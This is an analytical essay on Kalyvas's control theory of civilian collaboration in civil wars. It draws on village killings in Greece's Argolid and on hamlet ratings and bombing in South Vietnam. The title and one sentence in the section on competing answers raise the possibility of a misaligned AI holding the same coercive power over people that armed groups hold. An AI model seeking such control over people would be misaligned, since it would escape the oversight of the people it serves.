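# Territorial control and civilian collaboration in civil wars, and whether people would cooperate with a misaligned AI in the same way

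## What control and collaboration mean in a civil war

A civil war is a war inside one state, between armed sides that lived under the same authority when the fighting began. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) uses a similar definition in *Concepts*, the first chapter of his book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. It makes no assumption about what the sides want, and it covers most revolutions, ethnic insurgencies and anticolonial uprisings. It also covers resistance to a foreign occupier, because some local people usually fight on the occupier's side. Throughout Algeria's war of independence, from 1954 to 1962, more Algerians fought on the French side than in the independence movement's army. The definition excludes riots and ordinary banditry because they leave the state's claim to rule more or less intact.

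Scholars use "incumbent" for the government or occupying power and its allied forces, and "insurgent" for the armed group that challenges them. These terms are useful partly because they are neutral. Governments at war with their own citizens prefer to speak of bandits or terrorists, and in 1942 the German authorities in the occupied Soviet Union ordered their staff to write "bandit" instead of "partisan".

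Both sides in a civil war depend on the people who live where they fight. Civilians grow the food, pay the taxes, and know the paths and one another. Kalyvas counts as a civilian anyone who is not a full-time member of an armed group, including a farmer who carries messages for guerrillas at night. People have long disagreed about why civilians help one side and not the other. Kalyvas's influential answer is that most help whichever side controls the place where they live, more to stay safe than out of belief.

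### War without front lines

In some civil wars two armies face each other across a line, as they did in Spain between 1936 and 1939, and most people know who rules them. An irregular war has no such line because the insurgents are usually too weak to hold one, so they live among the population and fight from there. Kalyvas (2006), in the chapter *A Theory of Irregular War I*, describes the boundaries in these wars as blurred and shifting. When mapped, they look like a patchwork, and "the more detailed the map, the messier it looks".

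Territorial control is the extent to which one armed side can rule a place and keep its rival out. The incumbent controls a district when its troops and officials can move about safely day and night. Insurgents control a district when they can keep government forces out day and night, so the state cannot collect taxes or conscript young men there. Much territory fits neither description. In parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union, a garrison held nominal control while partisans raided and took reprisals at night. In other parts, German troops appeared only occasionally, to seize grain or round up labourers. Control is a matter of degree, and Kalyvas's model divides it into five numbered zones, from total incumbent control (zone 1) through an even balance (zone 3) to total insurgent control (zone 5).

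Kalyvas also distinguishes two ways a civil war can break up a state's sovereignty, its sole right and power to rule. Sovereignty is segmented when each side fully rules its own part of the country, and fragmented when both sides have limited rule over the same part. Under fragmented sovereignty, a villager has two rulers instead of one, and either may put her to death for obeying the other.

Fragmented areas persist because full control takes more soldiers than most armies have. One stretch of the occupied Soviet Union covered 43,000 square miles and had over 1,500 villages and collective farms. The Germans had fewer than 1,700 men there for security duties and assigned only 300 of them to active operations against the partisans. Partisans moved back into "pacified" areas as soon as the troops left.

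Even an army with plenty of soldiers has trouble telling fighters, spies and helpers from everyone else, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. An American officer in Afghanistan reckoned that two in every ten people in the village he was patrolling wanted to kill him, and that his job was to work out which two. In the best-known measure of the difficulty, the CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–68 made contact with insurgents. Kalyvas has this figure at second hand, from a 2003 book by Daniel Ellsberg, but monthly counts for 1964 show a similar proportion, with 451 contacts in 59,996 minor operations one month and 406 in 72,794 another. These figures measure how hard the insurgents were to find, but they are only indirect evidence of how much villagers concealed, because a patrol might make no contact if the guerrillas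 had gone elsewhere.

The problem hurts incumbents most, since mainly the weaker side hides. But insurgents face it too, because any neighbour or recruit may be an informer. According to one historian, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal within its own ranks than to German action between 1942 and 1944. In the Philippines, the communist New People's Army killed hundreds of its own members and supporters in 1986–88 because it feared they were informers.

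Information would solve the problem for either side, and civilians hold much of it. Sometimes they do not know who the fighters are, but Kalyvas argues that more often they know and keep quiet out of sympathy, fear, or a mixture of the two. After reviewing later research, Kalyvas (2012) accepted in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* that armies also learn a good deal from captured or defecting fighters, and that his original model had put too much weight on civilians as a source.

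### What people prefer and what they do

Nearly all writers on guerrilla war agree that neither side can win without "popular support", but they use the term to mean two different things. Attitudinal support is what people prefer, such as which side they want to win or whose cause they think is just. Behavioural support is what they do, such as hiding a fighter, paying a tax, voting or keeping silent. People's behaviour tends to match their preferences in peacetime, but Kalyvas argues that irregular war causes the two to diverge.

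His illustration comes from the American officer Stuart Herrington's account of Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam. A typical rice farmer there could easily spend midnight under a banner at a rally of the Vietcong, the communist insurgents, playing the part of an outraged and exploited peasant while a propaganda worker looked on. The next morning he might send his children to the new government school and walk to the village office to vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The local Vietcong would report that 90 percent of the villagers now supported the revolution. The village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all of them for anti-communist candidates. Both reports could be accurate about who turned up, but no one could learn from either what the farmer wanted.

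Social scientists call this observational equivalence. The same act fits contradictory motives, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the act alone. This left plenty of room for partisanship. People who favoured the rebels in a given war tended to attribute help for the rebels to belief and help for the government to coercion, and people who favoured the government did the reverse. This was one of the main points of dispute in the quarrel over American intervention in Vietnam.

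Direct evidence of attitudes is scarce and hard to interpret. In December 1943 officials of the Vichy regime, the French government that worked with the German occupiers, opened private letters in the Montpellier region and found 4,352 that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Kalyvas cites the count because it contradicts what observers at the time assumed about French opinion. But correspondents who suspected that a censor was reading had good reason to sound hostile to the resistance, so even private letters are doubtful evidence of what people believed.

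The distinction matters in practice because it affects how a government can win support. If support is an attitude, a government should win it by reform and economic development, the idea behind the phrase "hearts and minds", coined during the British campaign in Malaya. If support is behaviour, protection and threats can also produce it, whatever people feel.

Kalyvas responds by assuming as little as he can about individual motives. He supposes that a small minority is strongly committed and that most people behave in shifting and ambiguous ways. Some evidence supports the first assumption. The political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed a "five percent rule" for the share of a population that actively backs a rebellion, and a study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 found that strong supporters of both sides together averaged about 7 percent of the population. The proportion was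 much higher in the parts of El Salvador that Elisabeth Wood studied.

### Collaboration and defection

*Collaboration and Its Political Functions* (Digeser 2021) distinguishes three senses of "collaboration": a favourable one, as when two scientists collaborate on a paper; a condemning one, which took shape around Vichy France in the Second World War; and a more or less neutral one. Digeser warns that using the neutral sense in a wartime setting invites confusion, so a writer who means it that way has to say so. Historians of occupation often use a narrower definition. *Collaboration in Wartime France, 1940-1944* (Lemmes 2008), for example, counts only cooperation with the occupier that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond finding a way to coexist.

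Researchers who study irregular war need to use "collaboration" in its neutral sense, meaning any act by a civilian that helps an armed side, whatever the motive. A woman who feeds guerrillas because she believes in them is collaborating, and so is a neighbour who feeds them because she fears their rifles. A definition that required willingness would assume an answer to the question of why people help.

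Armed groups want active help from a few dedicated people and passive but exclusive help from everyone else. At a minimum, they insist that nobody betray them to the enemy. Kalyvas argues that they prefer grudging, partial help from people who deal only with them to fuller help from people who also deal with the other side.

Defection means helping the rival or withholding help from the side that rules. Kalyvas lists three types. Noncompliance covers complaining, dodging taxes, shirking and running away; one person can do it in secret or a whole village can do it in the open. Informing means passing information about one side to the other. It is private and individual, and it requires knowledge of one side and access to its enemy, so it thrives where there is no front line. Very few informers are enough to do damage, and in Vietnam the Vietcong were content with one or two secret helpers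 in a government-held hamlet. Switching sides is usually public, as when a fighter joins the enemy or a village sets up a militia against its former rulers. Kalyvas reserves the word "defection" for active help to the rival, so noncompliance is a borderline case in his usage. Armed groups are often less careful and treat a man who refuses to pay as if he had joined the enemy.

Much of this collaboration passes through local institutions. Governments tend to form militias of armed villagers, who guard their own area and know who comes and goes because they never leave it. Insurgents tend to prefer small committees of residents, who collect information and often have a say in whom the fighters punish. This difference may depend only on which side has spare guns.

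### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Armed groups get collaboration through persuasion, payment, services and force. Kalyvas classifies violence by how the killers choose their victims. Violence is selective when an armed group tries to establish what a particular person has done and punishes that person for it. It is indiscriminate when the group punishes people for where they live or which family, village or nation they belong to. In German-occupied Athens, for example, a patrol sent to the spot where a German soldier had died sometimes arrested the first fifty people who came down the street and shot them.

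Selective violence can be large in scale and unjust. Estimates of the number of people the Vietcong selectively assassinated over a decade and a half run as high as 50,000. Selective violence may also well kill innocent people, since it often relies on people denouncing particular neighbours, and their accusations can be false.

The distinction matters because of deterrence. If a group kills only informers, villagers can stay alive by not informing, but if it kills at random, good behaviour protects nobody and the other side may begin to look safer. Kalyvas specifies that this reasoning holds only if at least one side wants to govern the people it threatens and those people have a rival to turn to. Genocide fails the first condition because surrender does not save the victims, and the terror of a secure dictatorship fails the second. A Mozambican man made much the same point from experience,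 saying that a single armed force can do as it pleases, but where there are two, each has to take some care because people can go to the other.

### Why civilians help: the competing answers

According to the local control explanation, people collaborate with whoever rules the place where they live, because they put survival first and the ruling side can punish and protect them. The main tests come from Greece and South Vietnam, while occupied France and Spain test whether control precedes collaboration or results from it. Somalia and Russian-occupied Kherson, in southern Ukraine, show how far the explanation applies when the ruling side governs through payments, electricity and telephones. A misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, might hold the same sort of power over people.

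Others hold that civilians take risks because they believe a cause is right or because the regime has wronged them. El Salvador is a key case because peasants there helped the insurgents at great danger to themselves.

Another account explains collaboration mainly by resentment at how armed groups behave. On this view, the theft of a pig, a beating or the killing of a brother does more than any programme to push people towards the other side. The evidence comes from Afghanistan, the Russian shelling of Chechnya, and the Sunni tribes of Iraq that turned on al-Qaeda.

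A fourth answer is that neighbours use the war, and the armed men it brings, to settle quarrels that began before it. Researchers have tested this using denunciations in Guatemala and Ireland, and prewar party divisions in Spain. People can have both political and private motives. Kalyvas, for example, writes of gunmen who could have been both thieves and Taliban.

Finally, some communities have councils, leaders and habits of acting together that let them bargain with armed groups or refuse them. How a community is organised therefore affects whom it helps, if anyone. Colombia is the test case for this, because a number of villages there declared that they would help no armed group.

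## Greece: village killings and control, 1943–1949

Kalyvas first tested his model on Greece, where a civil war began in 1943, during the German occupation, and lasted until 1949. In 1941 the Communist Party had founded the National Liberation Front (EAM), which won a large popular following. Its army, ELAS, fought the Germans, rival resistance groups, and Greek troops who served on the German side. EAM's leaders admitted that they hated these Greek troops even more than they hated the Germans. In the war's second phase, after the Germans left in 1944, communist guerrillas fought the royal government, which Britain and later the United States supported. The insurgents were communist-led throughout the war, while the incumbents were the Germans and their Greek allies during the occupation and the Greek government afterwards.

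The test covers the Argolid, a farming region of the eastern Peloponnese in southern Greece, during the occupation years. The region's people were ethnically homogeneous, so ethnic hatred cannot explain who killed whom.

### Reconstructing the war village by village

In *Empirics II*, a chapter of his 2006 book, Kalyvas compares the villages of the Argolid. For each village, he needed to know how much control each side had at a given time, whom armed men killed, and why. He covered about seventy villages, according to *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his report to the foundation that funded a later part of the research.

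Much of the violence in civil wars goes unrecorded, and several Greek archives were closed or in poor condition. Kalyvas writes in *Data Sources*, an appendix to the book, that he was lucky to find the uncatalogued papers of the criminal courts of the whole eastern Peloponnese. Between 80 and 90 percent of the criminal trials there from 1945 to 1950 concerned the conflict. Most of these dealt with wartime crimes by the communist-led resistance, and the rest with crimes that right-wing militias committed after the occupation. The archive also held the records of a special court that tried people from the Argolid for collaborating with the occupiers.

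Most files contained long summaries of the trials, and many contained the entire case, with indictments, sworn statements, interrogation records, police reports, letters and photographs. These records can show who accused whom, and of what, which helps researchers tell selective killings from indiscriminate ones. Kalyvas combined them with interviews and secondary sources to reconstruct the course of the war in every locality.

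Kalyvas warns that postwar Greek justice was biased against the Left. The winning side ran the courts, so their files probably overstate killings by the resistance relative to killings by the Germans' Greek allies. They may also blame people for killings they had no part in. Interviews can correct some of this, but Kalyvas was working in the 1990s, about half a century after the events, and memories had had time to settle into a family's or a party's version. The bias matters less for his question, which was where each side killed, than for the balance of killings between the two sides. A prosecutor who wanted to convict a communist had no reason to care whether the village had been evenly contested or mostly under guerrilla control.

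### Where the killings fell

To kill selectively, an armed group needs local people to tell it who is helping its rival, and in Kalyvas's model they do so only when the group can protect them. Where the two sides are evenly matched, informing is too dangerous, because a victim's family can denounce the informer to the other side. Where one side is in total control, hardly anyone can defect, so there are few people to denounce. The model therefore predicts that selective killings will cluster where one side is dominant but not in total control (zones 2 and 4), and not in the evenly matched places where many people would expect them. It also predicts that indiscriminate violence will fall mainly on places the attacker does not control, where it has few informers to tell it whom to punish.

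Kalyvas reports that the results from the Argolid broadly support these predictions. Guy Lancaster, who reviewed *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, writes that the theory was wrong in a handful of cases. This is a good record for a theory that contradicts a common expectation. The sample is effectively smaller than the number of villages, though, because the same guerrilla bands and German columns moved through neighbouring villages, so events in one village partly depended on events in the next.

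In the book's *Introduction*, Kalyvas describes two villages in the hills above the Argolid plain, Manesi and Gerbesi, that show why he thought beliefs and social divisions predicted the killing poorly. Both villages were conservative and mostly of Albanian descent, and their people worked small family farms of about the same size. The two villages intermarried so often that they share many surnames. Many men from both joined resistance organisations, and both villages suffered German reprisals. In August 1944 guerrillas massacred five families in Gerbesi, including old people and young children. Neighbours and even relatives of the victims had helped to plan it. The same guerrillas also went to Manesi looking for victims, but the villagers stopped them.

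A difference in ideology, class or ethnicity can hardly explain why one village had a massacre and the other did not. A simple version of the control explanation also fits poorly, since the same armed men could enter both villages. The villages differed in how their residents responded when the guerrillas came, so the outcome depended on local people as well as on the armed group, as Kalyvas's emphasis on denunciation would suggest.

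The villages that did not fit the theory fall into two groups. In the first, the theory predicted killings that never happened. Kalyvas suggests that a norm of reciprocity had grown up in these places. Suppose the Germans' allies dominate a village, and a family with a grudge could safely denounce a left-wing neighbour but does not. Later the guerrillas take over, and the neighbour could safely denounce the family. He remembers that they spared him and keeps quiet. Each time the village gets through a dangerous period without a killing, a killing becomes less likely in the next one, even though it would still be rational for someone who wanted to be rid of a rival to denounce him.

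In other villages, more people died than the theory predicted, and Kalyvas points to revenge as an explanation. Someone whose brother has died because of a denunciation may denounce the person responsible without weighing the danger. Even so, Kalyvas found that people mostly took revenge when retaliation was unlikely, so control still affected when they acted on their anger, even if it did not cause it.

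Kalyvas added both explanations to account for villages that the model had got wrong, so the Argolid cannot be used to test them. They do suggest that the model, which treats each decision to denounce as if it were the first, leaves out what neighbours owe one another from earlier in the war.

### The replication in Almopia

Kalyvas extended the study to Almopia through fieldwork in 2000 and 2001, again using interviews and archives. Almopia, a region of northern Greece, was similar to the Argolid in many respects but ethnically diverse and polarised. If ethnic hatred drives the killing in civil wars, Almopia should have been more violent than the Argolid.

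Kalyvas found much less violence there. The ethnic groups lived apart and disliked each other, but this did not lead to mass killing. He attributes the difference mainly to how the two sides fought. They had different resources from the sides in the Argolid, the war was militarised to a different degree, and the incumbents were able to move people out of the mountains and close to well-defended towns. If ethnic division had any effect of its own, it seemed to reduce violence by acting as a deterrent where control was contested. He considers that effect possible but finds better support for ethnic division having no independent effect.

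An army that cannot hold every hillside can move people out of the mountains to ground it does hold. The guerrillas then have fewer people to get food from or to threaten.

Almopia is better evidence against the ethnic explanation than for the control explanation. A comparison between two regions cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from the effects of the regions' other differences. Kalyvas also wrote that his findings could not be generalised to all conflicts. The book adds some tests from elsewhere in Greece, but in his later review of the field, Kalyvas still called the Greek war a "limited setting" for testing the model.

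### What killings can show about collaboration

The Argolid study measures killings, so it tests Kalyvas's claim about collaboration only indirectly. Kalyvas links the two by assuming that armed groups learn whom to kill mostly from local people, and that local people inform when the side they help can protect them. A concentration of selective killings in zones 2 and 4 supports these assumptions, but it does not show that villagers changed sides.

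Some direct evidence supports the first assumption. A member of a rebel village committee told Kalyvas that "if arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers". In that village at least, the guerrillas acted on denunciations from residents. Some of these may have been false, and neighbours sometimes had private reasons for making them.

But the same pattern of killing could have other causes. Guerrillas who have almost won a district might kill the remaining officials and landowners to complete their takeover. Everyone knows who these people are, so no one would need to inform on them. A village under total guerrilla control might be peaceful because its people obey out of fear, because they agree with the guerrillas, or because everyone who disagreed has fled. In the model, people obey out of fear, but the number of deaths is zero in all three cases.

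Gonzalo Vargas's study of the Colombian oil city of Barrancabermeja illustrates the problem. Right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhoods there from two guerrilla groups, and Vargas found patterns that only partly matched the model. Kalyvas recounts in the same review that the guerrillas relied more on kidnapping and seizing property than on killing, so a count of homicides understated how much they coerced people. The paramilitaries killed many people in areas they already controlled. Some of these killings protected a trade in stolen petrol or a protection racket, and others enforced new rules of good conduct. Neither kind was meant to stop people from helping the enemy. A count of homicides in the Argolid could likewise miss beatings, arrests and burned houses, and could include some deaths that had nothing to do with defection.

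A second weakness is that Kalyvas judged both control and violence himself. He calls measuring control "a difficult and laborious task", and his book's appendix explains how he assigned places to the zones. But a researcher who knows that the guerrillas executed two men in a village may unintentionally read the other evidence as showing that they dominated it. If that happened even occasionally, the coding would account for part of the correlation between killings and dominant control. The usual safeguard is to have someone else code control from the sources without seeing the deaths. No other researcher appears to have recoded the Argolid villages in this way.

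*Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) combines Kalyvas's account of violence against civilians with the political scientist James Fearon's account of conflict between armed groups. In the model, an armed group attacks its rival when it expects to gain more from that than from violence against civilians, so as to avoid being left with only partial control. The paper does not reanalyse the Greek data, but if armies in Greece chose where to fight for full control, the villages that stayed in the middle zones were the ones where neither side thought an attack worthwhile. Those villages may differ from the rest in ways that also affect killing, such as being remote or poor.

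Reports from the second phase of the war give more direct evidence about collaboration. Between 1947 and 1949, British officials and the Greek gendarmerie, a rural police force, reported that anti-communist villagers in the Peloponnese gave in to the guerrillas while the guerrillas were stronger locally, and informed for the army once it came to stay.

This is better evidence for the theory, because the villagers' behaviour changed while their politics, as far as anyone could tell, did not. Anti-communists who helped communist guerrillas were acting against their beliefs, and fear of the people who ruled them is the obvious explanation. Their later informing for the army is weaker evidence, because their beliefs and the new balance of control both favoured it, and we cannot tell which mattered more. But they waited until the army could protect them, which suggests that belief was not enough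 on its own.

But people working for the Greek government or its ally wrote these reports, and they had partisan reasons to describe help for the guerrillas as reluctant and help for the army as sincere. Communist reports might likewise have described left-wing villagers' submission to the army as reluctant. Using both sets of reports would better test whether people on both sides of politics gave way to whoever held the village.

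### The dispute among Greek historians

The Argolid research also became part of a political argument in Greece. The Right won the war, and its account of the 1940s predominated until the military dictatorship fell in 1974. In that account, the communists had tried three times to seize power by force, in 1943–44, in December 1944 and in 1946–49. After 1974, histories that were sympathetic to the Left and focused on the resistance gained ground. Kalyvas presented a paper on the Argolid in London in 1999 and the next year published a chapter called "Red Terror", on left-wing violence during the occupation. In 2004 he and the political scientist Nikos Marantzidis published a ten-point manifesto in the Athens newspaper *Ta Nea* for what they called a "new wave" of research on the civil war. Later that year the newspaper published a supplement with a debate among 18 specialists on violence in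 the war.

The historians Thanasis Sfikas and Anna Mahera (2012), in *Does the Iliad need an Agamemnon Version?*, criticize the new wave on political and methodological grounds. They argue that it revives the old right-wing story of three communist attempts on power, and they quote a 2004 article in which Kalyvas wrote that the Left's defeat was a precondition for Greece's later prosperity. They also accuse the new wave of generalizing from events in a small area over a short period. Finally, they argue that its focus on violence leaves out what the Left was trying to achieve, so that the Left's killings appear as simple communist crimes.

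Their objection about choice bears most directly on the control explanation. They write that people in the 1930s and 1940s had to choose between fascism and antifascism, and between resisting the occupiers and working with them, and that historians should study those choices on their own terms. A theory that assumes most people were trying to stay safe will tend to overlook those who were not.

The new wave responded partly by attacking its critics. Sfikas and Mahera quote Kalyvas as writing in 2009 that much earlier work had been stuck on "sterile questions" that had more to do with the Left's anxieties than with research, and that it repeated myths scholars had already discredited. His opponents chose these quotations, but they do show how bitter the quarrel had become. Other responses were more substantive. Marantzidis argued that what researchers could generalise from a local study was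 its method, such as systematic data collection and attention to violence. Marantzidis and Antoniou (2011) surveyed more than 1,800 works on the civil war and argued that scholars had mostly viewed it through political identities and Cold War categories. They argued that the end of the Cold War had allowed research on subjects that earlier scholars had pushed to the margins.

The critics have a point about generalisation, which Kalyvas partly concedes when he calls Greece a limited setting. The charge of bias against the Left is harder to apply to his test. In his model, incumbents and insurgents kill for the same reasons and in corresponding zones, so communist ideology has no special role in explaining communist violence. Sfikas and Mahera also offer no rival count of the killings in the Argolid and no different coding of its villages. Their criticism applies mainly to how Kalyvas and his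 allies interpret the war, and to how much the safety explanation leaves out about people who joined EAM because they believed in it.

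## South Vietnam: hamlet ratings, killings and bombing

Kalyvas had to judge for himself which side controlled each village in the Argolid. In South Vietnam, American officers rated control during the war for their own use, long before anyone used the ratings to test Kalyvas's model. The ratings cover more than 10,000 hamlets, the clusters of houses that made up a Vietnamese village.

The insurgents were the Vietcong, backed by communist North Vietnam. The incumbents were the South Vietnamese government and the United States, which had over half a million troops in the country at the peak in 1969 and withdrew in January 1973.

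### How a hamlet got its rating

The American and South Vietnamese governments started the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967. American advisers living in the districts rated each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the ratings did not always match conditions on the ground, so the Americans hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes the new version, which advisers used from July 1969. It had 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, such as whether armed Vietcong were present, whether the local government collected taxes and whether children could get to a primary school.

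The advisers in charge were army officers, majors or above, with small staffs. They worked with South Vietnamese district chiefs, visited hamlets and interviewed residents. A typical district had 36 hamlets spread over 377 square kilometres. About 3 percent of the monthly records are blank because the Vietcong controlled the hamlet and nobody could collect answers.

A mainframe computer turned the answers into scores. It first treated a hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of the five classes, then revised those probabilities with Bayes's rule, using tables of how probable each answer was in each class of hamlet. An answer common in insecure hamlets and rare in secure ones made an E more probable and an A less so. The computer then averaged the classes by probability, counting an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and rounded the result. A hamlet with a 60 percent chance of being an A and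 a 40 percent chance of being a B would average 4.6 and score 5, while one with the chances reversed would average 4.4 and score 4. The computer did this for 19 topics and combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one rating, which went to military planners.

This was less exact than it looks, because the probabilities in the tables came from a survey of field officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

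Many people criticized the system during and after the war. One adviser wrote in his memoirs that overworked colleagues rushed the forms or handed them to subordinates, and that they raised the scores over time to show progress. Dell and Querubin reply that scores tended to fall in the years they study. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, add that general inflation would not matter much to them, since they compare hamlets with one another and make no claim about how many the government held. This is a good answer if all advisers inflated their scores to about the same degree, but a weaker one if inflation varied by district, particularly if it was higher in the most heavily bombed districts.

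Kocher and colleagues measure control using only the system's ratings of the presence and activity of Vietcong military units near each hamlet. They convert these ratings to a five-point scale, from full government control to full insurgent control, that corresponds to Kalyvas's zones 1 to 5. Because the scale measures armed presence, a hamlet with few Vietcong fighters but many secret helpers could be rated as more firmly under government control than it was.

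### Where each side killed

Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used the ratings to test the model's predictions about violence. The Vietcong killed selectively mainly in zone 4, where they were dominant but not in full control. South Vietnamese and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the places the rebels dominated most. Violence against civilians was less common in the most contested areas, and the two sides' violence did not overlap geographically.

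The Vietcong result matches the pattern Kalyvas had found in Greece, and this time people other than him had coded control. But the advisers rated Vietcong activity, and an assassination is a kind of activity. If a killing led an adviser to rate a contested hamlet as leaning towards the rebels, some of the correlation would come from the rating itself. As in Greece, the insurgents may also have killed officials they already knew about, without help from informers. The Vietcong kept blacklists of government personnel to hunt down once they controlled an area.

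The two sides also fought differently in South Vietnam, where only one had aircraft. In the basic model, both sides use violence in similar ways, which is one of the assumptions Kalyvas later said newer research allows him to relax.

In the 2009 data, American aircraft bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as hamlets under full government control, and about four times as often as the most contested ones. The later figures from Kocher and colleagues show the same pattern for a single month, September 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack fell within two kilometres of its centre, and the percentages below come from those counts.

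| Control in July 1969 | Hamlets | Bombed in September | Moved towards the government by December, if not bombed | Moved towards the government by December, if bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government | 1,103 | 1% | – | – |
| Moderate government | 2,865 | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| Contested | 3,161 | 8% | 29% | 23% |
| Moderate insurgent | 2,237 | 10% | 50% | 39% |
| Full insurgent | 709 | 41% | 49% | 26% |

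### Why bombing is a test of the model

Bombing in Vietnam was indiscriminate violence by Kalyvas's definition, so he would expect it to fail as a deterrent. Half the bombs from one common type of aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target. Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defence for much of the war, later acknowledged that it was hardly ever possible to tell Vietcong supporters from opponents and neutrals when bombing.

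But aircraft could pick out particular places, which is the best argument for the other side. If planes bomb rebel hamlets and leave government hamlets alone, residents have a reason to make the rebels leave. American leaflets made the threat openly. One showed a flattened village with the warning: "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". The threat could work only if unarmed villagers were able to get rid of men with rifles. No single family could do that, and a whole hamlet would have struggled to. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling reduced rebel attacks in Chechnya. Kocher and colleagues think this may be partly because the rebels there were more local and perhaps easier for their neighbours to influence.

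In the table, bombed hamlets did worse for the government at every level of control where improvement was possible. Among hamlets that were contested in July, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. A more serious problem is that commanders did not choose targets at random. They may have bombed places where they expected the Vietcong to attack or where the war was already going badly, and control of those places would have shifted away from the government even without bombing.

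Kocher and colleagues tried to address this problem in several ways. They first adjusted for Vietcong strength in the rest of the district, terrain, wealth and population, and bombing was still linked to later insurgent control. They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only by changing how likely the supposed cause is. If the outcome varies with the instrument, the supposed cause must affect the outcome.

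The researchers used control in July and August as an instrument for bombing in September, since hamlets where the Vietcong were strong in those months were more likely to be hit. They then looked at control in December, holding the September rating constant. The design works only if control in July and August has no connection with control in December except through September's rating and bombing.

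On this method, each extra air attack moved a hamlet between 1.2 and 1.5 points towards the Vietcong on the five-point scale, a very large effect for one attack. When the researchers replaced the number of attacks with a simple yes or no, the estimated effect of being bombed was 9.2 points, although a hamlet can move at most 4 points on the scale. Something must be inflating the estimates. The method in effect divides the instrument's link with December control by its link with September bombing. The link with bombing is weak, because the earlier ratings explain only about 1 percent of the variation in bombing left after the other factors, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any flaw.

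Dell and Querubin object that past control of a hamlet is unlikely to be a valid instrument for later control, and they are probably right. A hamlet where the Vietcong had deep roots in July probably still had them in December, and one imperfect rating in September would not fully capture that. Kocher and colleagues' two instruments passed a standard check of whether they give consistent answers, but both are the same measure taken a month apart, so they would share the same flaw.

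The matching results are more believable. Matching here compares each bombed hamlet with an unbombed one as similar as possible in population, wealth, terrain, distance from the border and control in July. A computer search for the closest matches produced a sample of 1,273 hamlets. A bombed hamlet that had been under full insurgent control was about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way than its unbombed counterpart. One under moderate government control was about 10 points less likely to keep that rating. Matching cannot account for differences that nobody recorded, such as a commander's knowledge that an attack was coming. The 2011 article is therefore fairly convincing about the direction of bombing's effect but a poor guide to its size.

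### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

Dell and Querubin found a better comparison by using the way the computer rounded scores. Hamlets that scored 4.49 and 4.51 on a topic were practically identical, but the computer rounded their scores to 4 and 5, which could make the difference between a final rating of A and B. Planners used the final rating, along with other information, to decide where to send aircraft, so rounding alone could give two similar hamlets different risks of being bombed. Comparing such hamlets is close to running a randomized experiment.

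Nobody in the field could have deliberately moved a hamlet's score across a rounding threshold, because the probability tables were secret and the computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin rebuilt those scores from the original answers, which survive on tape, and from tables they found in uncatalogued documents at an American army base.

Scoring just below a line raised the share of months in the next quarter with air or artillery strikes near a hamlet's homes by 5.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 28 percent. Hamlets just above and just below a line had been similar before the rating came out, both in earlier bombing and in most other respects. During the 1969 trial period, when the computer produced scores but nobody circulated them, scoring below a line made no difference to later bombing. Ground troops, naval forces and local militias did not respond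 to the score in the following quarter either, so the strikes are the likely cause of any later differences between the two groups.

The next table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome in the hamlet or village | Average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Local Vietcong guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 |
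| Vietcong extort money or goods from residents | 27% | +23 |
| Armed Vietcong present | 19% | +15 |
| Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 |
| Residents who take part in civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The rise in guerrilla squads is the most useful figure for a theory of collaboration, because the squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village and more of them meant that more local people were helping the Vietcong. An increase in full-time units could have meant only that commanders had moved them. The government also collected less in payments and the Vietcong took more, as the control explanation would predict.

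Bombing also led to more bombing. Strikes made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next rating, and the lower rating made further strikes more likely.

These estimates apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a rounded score. They do not cover places the Americans would have bombed anyway because they had good intelligence about a valuable target. About 81 percent of the hamlets in the comparison were near the line between A and B or between B and C, so the results are mostly about places the government held fairly well. Only 3 percent were near the line between D and E, although bombing was heaviest where the Vietcong were strongest.

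Most of the outcomes also come from the same forms that produced the ratings. An adviser might have reported more Vietcong to justify a strike, or fewer to show that it had worked. Dell and Querubin checked the results against military records and opinion surveys and found similar patterns. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the forms for a year after the Americans left, and the results for that year were statistically no different, so the American advisers' incentives are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

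### Fear, anger or both

Dell and Querubin's results are strong evidence against the idea that bombing frightened people into helping the government. They are less clear about why people helped the Viet Cong instead. Kalyvas's account is that they wanted protection, while a rival account is that they joined because the bombing made them angry.

Dell and Querubin lean towards anger as the explanation. They quote a North Vietnamese soldier who volunteered to go south after an American bomb killed his fiancée. They also cite RAND Corporation interviews with 2,400 prisoners and defectors between 1964 and 1968. Volunteers were more likely than conscripts to report grievances against the government, such as a false accusation or the killing or rape of a relative, but they were also more likely to report being poor. Bombing seems to have affected the economy more slowly and weakly than it affected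 security, so poverty is probably not the main explanation.

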